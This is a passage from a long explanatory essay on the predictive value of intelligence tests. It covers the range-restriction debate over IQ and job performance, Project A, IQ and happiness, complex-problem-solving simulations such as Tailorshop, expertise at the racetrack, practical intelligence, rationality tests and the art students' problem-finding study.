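Hunter estimated U at 1.5. With r = 0.36, the formula gives 0.54 / √(1 + 1.25 × 0.36²), or 0.50 (Hunter reported 0.51). The correction for range restriction, which Sackett and colleagues reject, therefore raised the estimate about twice as much as the correction for unreliable ratings did.

### How much hiring narrows the range

Hunter's data came from the General Aptitude Test Battery, which the US Employment Service gave to workers in hundreds of occupations. Nobody in these studies got a job because of their score. In about 80% of the studies, the people tested already had the job, and in the rest they were applicants whose scores the employer never saw.

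Employers could still have narrowed the range indirectly, by hiring on the basis of something related to ability, such as an interview. Sackett and colleagues calculated that if a firm hires the top half of its applicants by the test itself, the standard deviation of scores falls to 60% of its original value. If it hires the top 30% by another method that correlates at 0.5 with the test, the standard deviation falls only to 90%, and U is 1.1. They found no common hiring method that correlates with ability at much more than 0.5. To produce Hunter's U of 1.5, employers would have had to use a method that correlates at about 0.8 and hire only one applicant in twenty.

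Other reviews had gone wrong in a similar way. One, on European workers, took an average U of 1.61 from the few studies that provided one and applied it to all of them, although 78% had tested current employees. This helped to raise an observed correlation of 0.29 to 0.62. Sackett and colleagues admit that they had used such methods themselves and taught them to their students. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) recall in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, a follow-up for practitioners, that one of the journal's reviewers asked why they hadn't published the point 40 years earlier.

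Their own estimate, 0.31, is not corrected for range restriction. They averaged two sets of studies of the American battery, now covering all its jobs, with two reviews of European studies. When they assumed less reliable ratings and as much indirect restriction as they thought plausible, the estimate rose to 0.36.

About three quarters of the drop from 0.51 to 0.31 therefore comes from leaving out one correction, and the rest comes from using a broader set of studies. The further drop to 0.22 occurs because the raw correlation is also lower in the newer studies.

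### The case for a higher figure

Several psychologists have defended the old estimate or something close to it. Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, object that Sackett and colleagues reasoned about how much the range of scores should narrow when they could have checked the data. The battery's manual gives the standard deviation for every sample, and Hunter used those figures. Hiring also isn't the only thing that narrows the range. Employers dismiss people who can't cope and promote the best out of the job, and some of the strongest candidates turn down offers. If the scores of people in a job are less spread out than those of the population they came from, the correlation needs correcting, whatever the reason.

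This is a good argument, though Hunter compared the people in each job with the whole American workforce, and the applicants for any one job vary less than the whole workforce does. Ones and Viswesvaran cite evidence that the difference is only about 10%. If Hunter's U were reduced by 10%, to 1.35, correcting his 0.36 would give 0.46, which is much nearer to 0.51 than to 0.31.

They are less fair in claiming that Sackett and colleagues had no data. The 2022 paper cites 264 later studies of the same battery, done the same way, in which the standard deviation was 94% of the unrestricted value, which makes U only 1.06. If people had sorted into jobs as strongly as Hunter's figure implies, it is hard to see why this sorting had almost stopped by the time of the later studies.

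The defenders also disagree about how the sorting would work. Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, argues that people gravitate towards jobs that suit their ability, and that employers select for ability whenever they ask for qualifications or interview applicants. Cucina and Hayes, in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, think self-sorting is unlikely, because people are poor judges of their own ability and few of the jobs required a degree. They concede that nobody has a solid explanation of Hunter's figure.

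Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, challenge the advice against correcting studies of current employees for range restriction, and describe settings in which the range of scores would narrow considerably. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023), in *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis*, reply that such settings are uncommon.

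Part of the disagreement is about which population the correlation should describe. Cucina and Hayes point out that state employment offices used the battery to advise unemployed people, who probably resembled the workforce as a whole. A careers adviser wants to know how anyone who walks in would do in a given job, while an employer wants to know which of the actual applicants to hire, and the lower figure is probably more accurate for that purpose. The careers adviser's population seems more relevant to what the tests measure. That favours a correlation somewhat above 0.31, though Hunter's U still looks too high to justify 0.51.

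Job complexity also makes the headline figures hard to compare. The 0.51 was for jobs of medium complexity, while Sackett and colleagues combined all levels. Kulikowski and the other defenders say that ability predicts performance better in more complex jobs. That would fit Gottfredson's claim that a high IQ is most useful in novel and ambiguous settings. But complex jobs also require more learning, and the defenders themselves say that ability matters at work because abler people pick up job knowledge faster. A surgeon, for example, has to learn a great deal that other people have already worked out. The higher correlation in complex jobs could come from that learning, so it isn't necessarily evidence of skill with problems that nobody has defined.

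The low figure for this century is puzzling whichever side is right. Cucina and Hayes note that jobs have become more complex since the older studies, so the correlation should have risen. Sackett and colleagues suggest it fell because there are fewer manufacturing jobs and dealing with other people now matters more. Ones and Viswesvaran suspect the data, though they were commenting on a conference poster with a similar result (0.24) because the full paper had not yet appeared. They say that nearly everyone in the field accepted by 2000 that ability tests worked, so the published studies may have been mostly those with surprising results or a new test to promote. That could have happened, but they raise it only as a possibility. A refusal to correct for range restriction can't fully explain the low figure, since the full paper did make that correction for studies that tested people before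 they started work.

Neither side has changed its position. *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (2025), by Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, affirms the evidence for using the tests in hiring and admissions. Six of the critics co-wrote it, including Oh, Ones and Viswesvaran. In *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, Schoen takes a third position, that employers shouldn't rely on corrected correlations at all when they choose people. This view has some merit, because the correlation varies a lot between settings. By the 2022 estimates, the corrected correlation is below 0.13 in about one setting in ten.

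The tests still have some use in hiring. Their average correlation with job performance, 0.31, is higher than that of unstructured interviews (0.19) or years of experience (0.07). It is lower than that of structured interviews, in which every applicant gets the same planned questions (0.42), and tests of job knowledge (0.40). Cucina and Hayes reply that job knowledge tests partly measure ability, since scores on the two kinds of test correlate at about 0.50.

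### Supervisors' ratings and the US Army's Project A

All three headline figures rely mainly on ratings by supervisors, who see only some of what their staff do and may favour people they like. Cucina and Hayes argue that the ratings, rather than the ability tests, are the weak measure.

Their most striking evidence is from Project A, a large US Army research programme. General ability correlated at only 0.15 with a measure based on ratings by supervisors and fellow soldiers, but at 0.65 with general soldiering proficiency and 0.63 with core technical proficiency. All three figures are corrected for range restriction but not for unreliable measurement of performance. Without any correction, the 0.65 was 0.47. By the formula for pairs, the soldier with the higher ability score would have the better ratings 55% of the time and the better score for general soldiering proficiency 73% of the time.

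Random error in the ratings can't account for a gap this size. It could reduce 0.65 to 0.15 only if the reliability of the ratings were about 0.05, and ratings are much more reliable than that. So the ratings and the proficiency scores must largely measure different things, and it is hard to say which better reflects how well someone does the job.

The proficiency scores are closer to an ability test than the ratings are. They combined written tests of job and training knowledge, hands-on tests in which soldiers carried out tasks, and some of the ratings. The test designers chose every question and task and decided in advance what counted as doing it properly. A soldier who is good at taking tests therefore has an advantage on both the ability test and the proficiency scores. The ratings may reflect favouritism, but they may also reflect whether a soldier notices that something needs doing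 or helps without being asked, which proficiency tests give no one a chance to show. The 0.15 correlation is for a statistical factor that captures what the ratings had in common, which could include a rater's general impression of a soldier as well as real differences in performance.

A fairer comparison leaves out the written tests. Cucina and Hayes reanalysed data that Hunter had collected on other groups of workers and found that ability correlated at 0.49 with hands-on tests and at 0.27 with supervisors' ratings, after correcting for unreliability in both outcomes. The gap is smaller than in Project A but still large, which suggests that ability tests predict more than skill with pencil and paper. Cucina and Hayes also cite a study of 14,892 people in which reasoning scores correlated at 0.27 with accuracy in firing a handgun at a stationary target. They find it absurd that ability should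 predict marksmanship as well as or better than it predicts performance in a whole job, and they blame the supervisors' ratings. One could also conclude that a shooting test resembles a reasoning test, because both set a defined task with an agreed standard of success.

Sackett and colleagues also object that hands-on tests show what people can do when they try their hardest, while a job depends on what they usually do. Cucina and Hayes doubt that all the participants were trying their hardest, because researchers often tell participants that the results are only for research. They also note that in Project A, personality correlated slightly more with the proficiency scores (about 0.25) than with the ratings (0.18). That would be surprising if only ability mattered on a proficiency test.

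Cucina and Hayes also report a 2003 analysis, led by Hayes, that separated types of reasoning test. Nonverbal tests are the type to which Raven's matrices belong. The correlations in this table include corrections for both unreliability and range restriction:

| Type of reasoning test | Supervisors' ratings | Simulations of work tasks | Results in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonverbal | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
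| Verbal | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Quantitative | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.55 |

All three types of test predict results on the simulations much better than they predict the ratings. Nonverbal tests do worst in every column, and the gap is widest for training, where trainees have to follow instructions and learn from written material. Some of the samples were small (the nonverbal figure for simulations comes from 1,229 people), so the exact values are uncertain. Still, the evidence for general ability tests probably overstates how useful a score on Raven's alone would be to an employer.

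Studies of work provide solid evidence that people who do well on the tests also tend to do well on quite different tasks, including physical ones, provided that someone else sets the task and can check the result. The correlation with success in a whole job is lower but still positive. It is probably lower partly because some performance ratings are biased or careless, and partly because jobs include things that no test covers. Nobody has measured how much each of these contributes.

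### Why high scorers aren't happier

Living well is an even less clearly defined problem than doing a job. The psychologist Adam Mastroianni argues in Experimental History that intelligent people are little or no more satisfied with their lives than others, even though Gottfredson's definition of intelligence includes "figuring out" what to do, which one might expect to help. Of the two meta-analyses he cites, one found no relationship between intelligence and happiness, and the other found at most a tiny one. In a large, nationally representative British study, people with the lowest scores were slightly less happy than everyone else, but otherwise intelligence made little difference.

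Mastroianni also analysed 50 years of the General Social Survey, which gives American adults a short vocabulary test and asks whether they are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. Among 30,346 respondents, the correlation between vocabulary score and happiness was −0.06. If the formula for pairs also held here, the higher scorer would be the happier one 48% of the time. Ten or so vocabulary questions and a choice of three answers are crude measures of intelligence and happiness. But crude measures only pull a correlation towards zero, so they can't explain why this one is slightly negative, and a strong positive correlation would probably still have shown up as positive.

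According to Mastroianni, this is because intelligence tests contain only well-defined problems, while living a life you like is a poorly defined problem that takes completely different skills. What makes one person happy can make another miserable, what worked at 21 may not work at 31, almost anything might matter, and nobody else can check your answer.

He supports this with stories of people with very high scores, or great talent at chess, who went on to hold absurd beliefs or wreck their own careers. These stories show that a high score does not prevent foolishness, but they cannot show that high scorers are as foolish as everyone else, because he chose them for being foolish. A better argument is that Americans gained about 15 IQ points over the last generation or so, along with better medicine and better cars, and reported no more happiness than before. But Flynn's work suggests that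 a rise in scores may not reflect an equal rise in ability, so this is weak evidence about what greater ability would do for happiness.

The explanation also fits poorly with the evidence from work. If the two kinds of problem took completely different skills, ability should predict performance less well as jobs get messier, but defenders of the tests report the opposite. Mastroianni could answer that even messy jobs contain many well-defined problems, and that these produce the correlation. That may be right, but then the positive correlation at work is weak evidence against the theory, and the zero correlation with happiness is equally weak evidence for it.

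Happiness may be a poor test of problem-solving because people adapt to their circumstances. Someone who escapes a low income by getting a better job may be delighted for a few months and then feel much as before. Mastroianni himself says that relief from hunger, loneliness or pain makes people happier but that the returns soon diminish, which would fit the British finding that only the lowest scorers are less happy. A commenter on the essay added that differences in happiness are mostly due to genes and personality. If so, no skill could make much difference to happiness, including skill with poorly defined problems. High scorers may also get more of what they want and then expect more, so that the two effects cancel out.

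The same reader made a more basic objection, that most people aren't mainly after happiness. People work long hours and accept long commutes because they want money, status or a certain self-image, and intelligent people are better at getting these things. This fits the evidence that IQ predicts what kind of job people get. Mastroianni could partly reply that deciding what to want is part of the problem of how to live, and that intelligence tests don't measure how well people do it. Yet someone who knowingly prefers an important job to a contented life has not made a mistake, even though they would count as a failure if judged by a happiness survey.

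Mastroianni says that there is no test of skill at solving poorly defined problems, and not even a good word for that skill. Without such a test, we can't determine what IQ tests leave out from the lack of a link between IQ and happiness. IQ tests might miss a whole kind of problem-solving, as he believes, or they might capture a good deal of it and happiness might depend on other things.

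## The simulated shirt factory, the racetrack and tests of rational judgement

German psychologists have been trying for about forty years to make a test of skill at poorly defined problems, though Mastroianni claims that no such test exists. Dietrich Dörner and his colleagues complained that the items in intelligence tests are static, well-defined and open to view, unlike most problems in life. They dismissed what such items measure as "test intelligence" and instead put people in charge of simulated towns and businesses.

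### A year in the shirt factory

The best known of these simulations is Tailorshop, which Dörner designed with a business expert in the early 1980s. The player runs a small company that makes shirts. The usual version has 24 linked variables, according to *Fluid Ability (Gf) and Complex Problem Solving (CPS)* (Kyllonen, Anguiano Carrasco and Kell, 2017). The player controls some directly, by buying machines and materials, hiring workers, and setting wages, advertising and the price of a shirt. The program calculates the others, such as sales and the workers' motivation. After each round of decisions, a simulated month passes and the screen displays the new figures, with arrows showing what rose or fell. Players typically explore for six simulated months, then start again and have twelve to make the company as valuable as they can.

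Nobody tells the people running the simulated shirt factory how its variables are linked. Suppose unsold shirts are piling up. A lower price might clear them but would bring in less per shirt. Higher wages motivate workers to produce more, which would help if shirts were scarce but makes this surplus worse. The factory's situation also changes, so a decision that was right in March can be wrong in June. A Raven's item, by contrast, stays the same while the test-taker thinks about it, and the page contains everything needed to answer it. Birney and Beckmann (2022), in *Intelligence IS Cognitive Flexibility*, object that psychologists infer how flexible people are from tests that never require adapting.

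Tailorshop is still a posed problem. The player doesn't choose to run a shirt factory, and researchers who want to compare players have to give them all the same goal. Süß and Kretzschmar (2018), in *Impact of Cognitive Abilities and Prior Knowledge on Complex Problem Solving Performance*, admit that this makes the task less realistic, because people seldom have a single clear goal in life. The scored version therefore has one feature on Simon's list, a definite test of success, but lacks another, because the player has no accurate account of what each action does.

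### Why the early studies found no link with intelligence

The first studies found correlations near zero between scores on intelligence tests and success in the simulations. Dörner's group concluded that the simulations measured a separate ability, which they called operative intelligence. But a correlation near zero may also mean that one of the measures is poor, and Süß and Kretzschmar criticize both.

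Players in the early studies usually had only one attempt, which is too few to measure their skill reliably. The goals were sometimes so vague that a player could achieve what they thought was the aim and still do badly by the researchers' standard. The researchers also often used a broad intelligence score, which includes abilities that are of little use in running a factory. This could weaken the correlation with success considerably. If a score adds up four unrelated abilities, equally weighted, and the only one that helps correlates at 0.40 with success, the total will correlate at 0.40/√4, or 0.20. Real abilities are related to one another, so the loss is usually smaller.

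Süß and his team tried to correct these faults in 1990 with 137 students from 13 Berlin high schools, using a version of Tailorshop with 27 variables. Each student ran two factories with different starting conditions, for about 50 minutes each, and the researchers ranked the students on each run by total assets at the end of the simulated year. Ranks in the two runs correlated at 0.67, which implies a reliability of about 0.80 for the combined score. The intelligence test had many tasks and gave separate scores for reasoning, memory, speed and creativity (producing many ideas quickly). The students also took an economics test and, after two simulated months of guided practice, a long test of what they had understood about the simulation.

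| Measure | Correlation with success in Tailorshop |
|---|---|
| Memory | −0.03 |
| Speed | 0.08 |
| Creativity | 0.22 |
| Reasoning | 0.34 |
| General intelligence (all four combined) | 0.22 |
| Knowledge of economics | 0.36 |
| Knowledge of the simulation before the scored runs | 0.51 |

The four abilities together accounted for 15% of the variation in success, and only reasoning made a clear contribution of its own. The knowledge tests accounted for 34%. Good reasoners seem to have done better mainly because they knew more. In a rough breakdown based on the published correlations, about 0.17 of the 0.34 correlation between reasoning and success comes through knowledge of the simulation and about 0.06 through knowledge of economics. The remaining 0.12 is the direct effect of reasoning, which is small enough to be chance in a sample of this size. The study could easily have missed a modest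 direct effect, although Süß and Kretzschmar say there was none.

This result is more favourable to intelligence tests than it may sound. Students learned about the simulation partly by forming hypotheses from brief experience with it, and their reasoning scores correlated at 0.46 with how much they had understood. Critics had said the tests don't measure this ability to work out how an unexplained system behaves. However, the researchers measured understanding with another test made up of questions with right answers, and all the students had played an earlier version of Tailorshop the year before.

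In a second study, 152 students at the University of Magdeburg managed a forestry company with 85 variables for 50 simulated months. The designers had made up the names of the trees, pests and fertilisers so that real knowledge of forestry would be little help, and it hardly correlated with success (0.16). Reasoning again correlated with success at 0.34. Reasoning about shapes, which Raven's requires, predicted success as well as reasoning about numbers, probably because the program presents much of its information in charts. In Tailorshop, where the information is mostly figures, numerical reasoning was the best single predictor (0.36). How well a test predicts success in a simulation therefore depends partly on how the simulation presents its information.

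Other studies also indicate that the early result was wrong. *Complex problem solving and intelligence* (Stadler, Becker and colleagues, 2015) combined 47 studies with 13,740 participants in total and found an average correlation of 0.43 between intelligence scores and performance in such simulations. If two people are compared, the one with the higher intelligence score would do better in the simulation 64% of the time, by the formula used above for job performance.

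The simulations also show little sign of a separate ability. When researchers gave university students Tailorshop, a simulated power plant and a simulated high-technology company, success in one correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with success in another, and ordinary intelligence tests could explain almost everything the three had in common. This is awkward for Mastroianni's theory, because if poorly defined problems took a single skill completely different from the one in IQ tests, people who were good at one simulation should have been good at the others for reasons the tests missed. Perhaps the simulations aren't messy enough to need that skill. Or there may be no such general skill, and success in each simulation may depend on reasoning and on much that is specific to factories or power plants.

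One finding does support the critics. Goode and Beckmann varied how much people knew about the structure of a simulated system. Fluid intelligence correlated highly with performance when they explained the structure, but the correlation was low when they didn't. So the tests predicted success best when someone else had already partly defined the problem. Kyllonen and colleagues suggest that discovering the rules also depends on other things, such as motivation, and that it is hard to settle whether these are part of problem solving or just interfere with measuring it.

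### Many small systems instead of one large one

Tailorshop takes about an hour and gives one rather unreliable score. In the 2000s, psychologists began to replace it with sets of tiny systems, each with two or three controls and about as many outcomes. The player explores a system for a few minutes, draws a diagram of the links between controls and outcomes, and tries to reach a target in four steps. The 2012 PISA problem-solving test used tasks of this kind, which may be one reason its results followed those in mathematics so closely.

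One such task is about training a handball team. The labels ("training A", "training B") give nothing away. With invented numbers, the hidden rules might be:

- new motivation = old motivation + 2 × A
- new exhaustion = old exhaustion + A + 3 × B

A player who sets A to 1 and leaves B at 0 sees motivation rise by 2 and exhaustion by 1. Setting B to 1 and A to 0 raises exhaustion by 3 and doesn't change motivation. The player now knows every link. To raise motivation by 4 and exhaustion by 5, the player must set A to 2 and B to 1.

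Funke, Fischer and Holt (2017) point out in *When Less Is Less* that varying one thing at a time perfectly solves practically every task in the set. In one study, how consistently people used this strategy correlated at 0.97 with how well they understood the systems, after correction for measurement error. The strategy is no use for running Tailorshop, which has far too many controls and delayed effects to test one at a time in twelve months.

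In *Sometimes less is more. Comparing the validity of complex problem solving measures*, Greiff, Stadler and colleagues (2015) nevertheless concluded that the small systems were a more valid measure than Tailorshop. German university students took three tests made of small systems and played Tailorshop. Their results on the three tests correlated more highly with one another than with their Tailorshop results, even among students with equal reasoning scores.

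Funke and his co-authors, who had helped to develop both kinds of task, thought the comparison unfair because it set one run of Tailorshop against 28 small tasks. Tests that resemble one another are also bound to correlate, whether or not they measure what their designers intended. Kretzschmar (2017), in *Sometimes Less Is Not Enough*, added that the only measure of intelligence was a set of figure puzzles, and that the Tailorshop players took no knowledge test, though one would have prompted them to think about the system. He also recalculated the results for school science grades and found that, among students with equal reasoning scores, performance on the small systems correlated with grades at an average of 0.18 and performance on Tailorshop at 0.12, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

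In their rejoinder, *Sometimes More is Too Much* (2017), Greiff, Stadler and colleagues concede that one simulation is a small sample and that their measure of intelligence was narrow. To the criticism that the small systems are too similar to one another, they reply that matrix puzzles also look alike and follow a few construction rules, yet are among the best-supported tests in psychology. That is a fair defence of similar items, but the support for matrices comes from decades of correlations with very different tests and outcomes. The small systems have little such evidence yet. Funke and colleagues found only three published studies of the systems in working adults, and in these, scores added very little to the prediction of pay and had no significant relation to job complexity. In two other studies, Tailorshop scores correlated at 0.22 and 0.29 with ratings of job performance among people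 of equal reasoning ability. The studies used different outcomes and samples, so they can't settle which kind of task is better, but they don't suggest that the small systems are more closely related to work than Tailorshop is.

In Stadler's meta-analysis, intelligence correlates at 0.34 with success in large realistic simulations and at 0.58 with success in the small systems. Reliability explains some of the gap, since averaging many short tasks removes luck. To explain all of it, the large simulations would have to be only about a third as reliable as the small systems, because (0.34/0.58)² is 0.34. That might be true of the worst early studies, but the two Berlin runs were much more consistent than that. Süß and Kretzschmar think the rest of the gap arises because knowledge of business or anything else is no use in the small systems. The designers made these tasks reliable and fair to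 people without such knowledge, which also made them more like items in an intelligence test.

Two studies that corrected more thoroughly for measurement error in Tailorshop estimated higher correlations with reasoning, at 0.76 and 0.86. If those figures are right, reasoning largely determines how well people would do on average over many runs. But a real manager gets only one run at a particular company, and the lower figures are the better guide to a single run.

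### A day at the races

Players in the simulations are beginners or nearly so. Stephen Ceci and Jeffrey Liker wanted to know whether IQ mattered among people who had spent years on one complicated problem, so they chose men who regularly bet on horses. They asked 30 of them to study the published records of the horses in real races and predict the odds at the start. They classed 14 of the men as experts and 16 as non-experts, based on how well they did this.

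The researchers then presented pairs of horses with varying records and worked out from the men's judgements how they combined the facts. A simple method is to add up points, so many for a fast finish and so many for a good driver:

rating = a × (finishing speed) + b × (driver's record) + …

The experts did something more complicated, and let the importance of one fact depend on others. A slow finish, for example, says less about a horse that had to go wide around the field than about one with a clear run. To describe this, a model needs terms in which facts multiply each other:

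rating = a × (finishing speed) + c × (finishing speed) × (clear run) + …

In *A Day at the Races*, Ceci and Liker found that the experts' judgements fitted a model with many such interactions, involving up to seven facts at a time. IQ did not predict who reasoned this way. The experts had an average IQ of 100.8 and the non-experts 99.3. Ceci and Liker's summary says that regular racegoers use extremely complex reasoning to pick winners, even though some have low IQs.

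The study is good evidence that a person with a modest IQ can learn to think in a complicated way about a familiar subject, but poor evidence that IQ makes no difference. If scores in the two groups were as spread out as in the general population, the 1.5-point gap between them has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so a substantial advantage for the experts could have gone unnoticed. *Domain-General Models of Expertise* (Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald, 2019) reports a 1988 reanalysis of the data by Douglas Detterman and Kerry Spry, in which IQ correlated with picking the top horse at 0.35 among the experts and −0.25 among the non-experts. But with only 14 experts and 16 non-experts, all men, the true correlations could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7 for the experts and from −0.7 to 0.3 for the non-experts. The reanalysis therefore weakens Ceci and Liker's conclusion but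 does not establish the opposite one.

Research on other games has used larger samples. In 19 studies of chess, the average correlation between mental ability and skill was 0.22. For fluid intelligence, it was 0.33 among unranked players and 0.10 among ranked ones. This may mean that reasoning matters less once people have learned the game, but it is hard to be sure because the unranked players were nearly all children, the ranked ones were nearly all adults, and the two groups' skill was measured differently.

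In a study of 263 Go players, fluid intelligence correlated at 0.27 with success at choosing the best move in a position they hadn't seen before, and the correlation was not significantly lower among experts than among beginners. But fluid intelligence had no significant correlation with the players' actual rank. Hambrick and colleagues suggest that strong players can steer a real game towards positions they know, which the move-choosing task prevented. A player who does this is in effect choosing which problem to solve. Range restriction is another possible explanation, because the researchers calculated these correlations separately for beginners, experts and so on.

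Skill at the racetrack was also narrow. In a follow-up, *A day at the stock market*, Ceci, Rosenblum and de Bruyn reported that people did not apply it to an unfamiliar problem about shares until somebody pointed out the similarity. They could reason well enough to solve the new problem, but they didn't notice that the same reasoning applied.

Whether to bet at all is a separate decision. Racetracks keep a share of the stakes, so the average bettor loses. Even so, a study of military test scores and betting records found that men with higher IQs were more likely to bet on horses, spent more, and chose more complex bets (Neuroscience News, *Men With Higher IQ More Likely to Bet on Horse Racing*). The result was mainly due to numerical ability. These men may simply enjoy the puzzle and regard the money as spending on a hobby.

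### Practical intelligence

The psychologist Robert Sternberg proposed that skill like the racegoers' is a separate kind of intelligence. He calls it practical intelligence and distinguishes it from the analytical kind that IQ tests measure. Practical intelligence depends on tacit knowledge, which people pick up from experience and are seldom taught, such as how to get a proposal past a difficult boss. His tests describe a situation like this and list several responses, and the test-taker rates how good each one is. The score usually depends on how closely the ratings match those of people who are successful in the field.

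Kyllonen and colleagues describe a trial at the University of Michigan that gave business students a test like this and some longer problems. In one of the longer problems, the student is the personnel manager of a factory where employees are working too much overtime and morale is low. The student reads employment figures and a job satisfaction survey, identifies the underlying problem, proposes a solution, and explains how to tell whether it is working. Alumni and other students judged the answers. Both kinds of test improved somewhat on the usual business-school entrance exam in predicting grades. This is encouraging, particularly for the longer problems, because they require students to work out what is wrong. But grades are an odd way to validate a test of practical intelligence, because practical intelligence is supposed to be an ability that school doesn't reward.

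Sternberg and his colleagues went further and argued that practical intelligence is a general ability, distinct from g, that predicts success in everyday life at least as well as g does. In *Dissecting practical intelligence theory* (2003), Gottfredson argued that these claims went far beyond the evidence, which came from a few selectively reported studies, and that Sternberg had disregarded the much larger body of research on g and job performance. Many of the participants were students at selective universities or people already established in demanding careers, so range restriction would make g look less important. Sternberg replied that she had ignored much of his research, including studies of teaching.

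Gottfredson's argument about generality is the more convincing one. A sales manager's tacit knowledge is about selling, and there is no particular reason to think that someone who has it would also know how to lead a platoon. A test of it may be closer to a test of job knowledge, which predicts performance well but is not considered a kind of intelligence. The scoring also treats the experts' usual answer as the right one, so someone who saw a better solution would lose points.

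Tacit knowledge can still be important. In the Berlin study, too, knowledge of a particular system predicted success better than reasoning did. The two sides disagree about whether this knowledge comes from a separate general ability or from ordinary intelligence and experience, and it is hard to tell which from Sternberg's tests.

### Intelligence without rationality

Keith Stanovich, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, is content to leave the word "intelligence" to the IQ tests. In Scientific American's *Rational and Irrational Thought*, he argues that they miss something else, the ability to form sensible beliefs and act on them. He calls the lack of it in an intelligent person "dysrationalia". One of his examples comes from the computer scientist Hector Levesque:

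Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The options are yes, no, and "cannot be determined".

More than 80% of people say that it can't be determined, because they aren't told whether Anne is married. But the answer is yes either way, since if Anne is married, she is looking at George, who is unmarried, and if she isn't, Jack, who is married, is looking at her. Most people can work this out when they know they have to go through the possibilities, for instance when "cannot be determined" is not among the options. Few do it unprompted, and Stanovich and his colleagues found that people with high IQs were only slightly more likely to do so.

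An IQ test gives this prompt throughout. People who open a booklet of matrices know that each grid has a rule and that their first guess may be wrong. Someone buying a car or reading about a new diet gets no such warning, and has to notice that there is something to work out. Stanovich thinks that people are "cognitive misers", who use the least effortful way of thinking that seems adequate. In another well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many students at Harvard, Princeton and MIT said that the ball costs 10 cents, though they all knew enough algebra to solve the puzzle. If the ball costs x dollars, then x + (x + 1) = 1.10, so the ball costs 5 cents.

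The other cause of irrationality he identifies is missing knowledge, especially of probability and scientific inference. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test for it catches every case but gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy people. Out of 1,000 people, about 50 healthy ones will test positive along with the one who is ill, so someone who tests positive has about a 2% chance of having the disease. When people are asked for this chance, their most common answer is 95%.

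These failings are related to IQ to different degrees. Resisting the easy answer correlates with IQ at 0.20 to 0.30, and having the right knowledge at 0.25 to 0.35. By the formula for pairs, the person with the higher IQ would be more rational 56% to 61% of the time. Stanovich finds that "my-side bias", the tendency to judge matters from one's own point of view, has almost no relation to IQ. He and Richard West told some Americans that a German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill people in other vehicles, and 78% thought the United States should ban its sale. Others read that the dangerous car was American, and only 51% thought Germany should ban it. More intelligent people showed much the same bias. This makes sense if intelligence helps people answer a question, while the bias comes from not thinking to ask how the case would look from Germany.

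Stanovich sometimes overstates his case. He says that people with high IQs are no less likely to be cognitive misers, but a few lines later he gives the correlations of 0.20 to 0.30, which mean that they are somewhat less likely. A single puzzle is also an unreliable measure, a problem that affected the early studies of Tailorshop too.

In 2016 Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak published a full test of rational thinking, made up of many such tasks. Critics soon pointed out that total scores on it correlated with cognitive ability at about 0.7, which is as high as the correlation between some pairs of intelligence tests. The low correlations for single tasks and the high one for the total are quite compatible. If each of k tasks correlates at r with IQ and at s with each of the others, then:

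correlation of the total with IQ = k × r / √(k + k × (k − 1) × s)

With 20 tasks, an r of 0.25 and an s of 0.10, this comes to 0.66. Whatever is peculiar to each task averages out, leaving mostly what the tasks share with IQ tests.

So if rationality means a general tendency to do well on such problems, IQ tests measure a large part of it. But with a correlation of 0.7, the person with the lower IQ score is still the more rational one in a quarter of pairs, and someone with a high average over 20 tasks can still make a serious mistake in one of them. Stanovich's point about noticing also still stands, because his test can examine it only in part. People taking the test aren't told what kind of thinking each puzzle needs, but they know that they are looking at a puzzle.

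## The art students: finding a problem against solving one

In 1964 the psychologists Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi gave students at the School of the Art Institute of Chicago a much more open task than the puzzles in Stanovich's test. They supplied the materials, allowed an hour, and let the students decide what the problem was. Their 1976 book on the study, *The Creative Vision*, is still the best-known evidence that finding problems matters more to creative work than solving them.

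### An hour with 27 objects

Thirty-one students came to the studio, one at a time. On one table lay 27 objects, among them an old book, a prism, some grapes and a gearshift. Each student could take any number of them, arrange them on an empty table and draw the result. A researcher sat in the corner taking notes.

According to Sawyer, who later studied under Csikszentmihalyi, about half the students chose and arranged their objects quickly, sketched an outline, and spent the rest of the hour developing it. The others picked things up, turned them over, changed the arrangement, switched materials, erased their drawings and started again. Some of them went on like this for 50 minutes and had to rush to finish.

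The researchers scored these differences by looking at how many objects a student handled, how the student interacted with them, and how unusual the chosen ones were (Kovar, 1983, *The Relationship of Perceptual-Cognitive, Affective and Bio-Social Factors to Artistic Success*). They thought problem finding continued during the drawing itself, because an artist who changes the composition halfway through is still deciding what the problem is.

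Csikszentmihalyi then hung the drawings in an exhibition without the students' names and asked five professors to rate them. HKU's *Problem finding in art*, an extract from a textbook by Sawyer, says that the students who had spent their time formulating the problem produced "far more creative" work. The correlations are more mixed. Abdulla lists four from the researchers' 1971 paper (0.13, 0.25, 0.48 and 0.54) but doesn't say which measure each one is for. Even with a correlation of 0.54, the student who did more problem finding would get the higher rating in only about 68% of pairs of students. With 31 students, the true value of that correlation could be anywhere from 0.23 to 0.75, and the two lowest correlations could easily be due to chance.

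### Five years after art school

Five years after the students graduated, the researchers traced 27 of them and asked who was still painting, who had a dealer or gallery shows, who had sold work and whose work was in museums. The problem finders had been far more successful. Of the 11 students who had done the least problem finding, 8 had left art altogether. According to edCircuit, the problem finders were again ahead in another follow-up 18 years after the experiment.

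Sawyer calls the findings decisive, but the numbers are too small for that. According to his textbook, about half of the students had given up art. If so, 13 or 14 of the 27 had left, including 5 or 6 of the 16 who had done more problem finding and 8 of the other 11. If a student's way of working had nothing to do with leaving, at least 8 of those 11 would still be among the leavers between 4% and 8% of the time. The difference is therefore suggestive but could be a coincidence.

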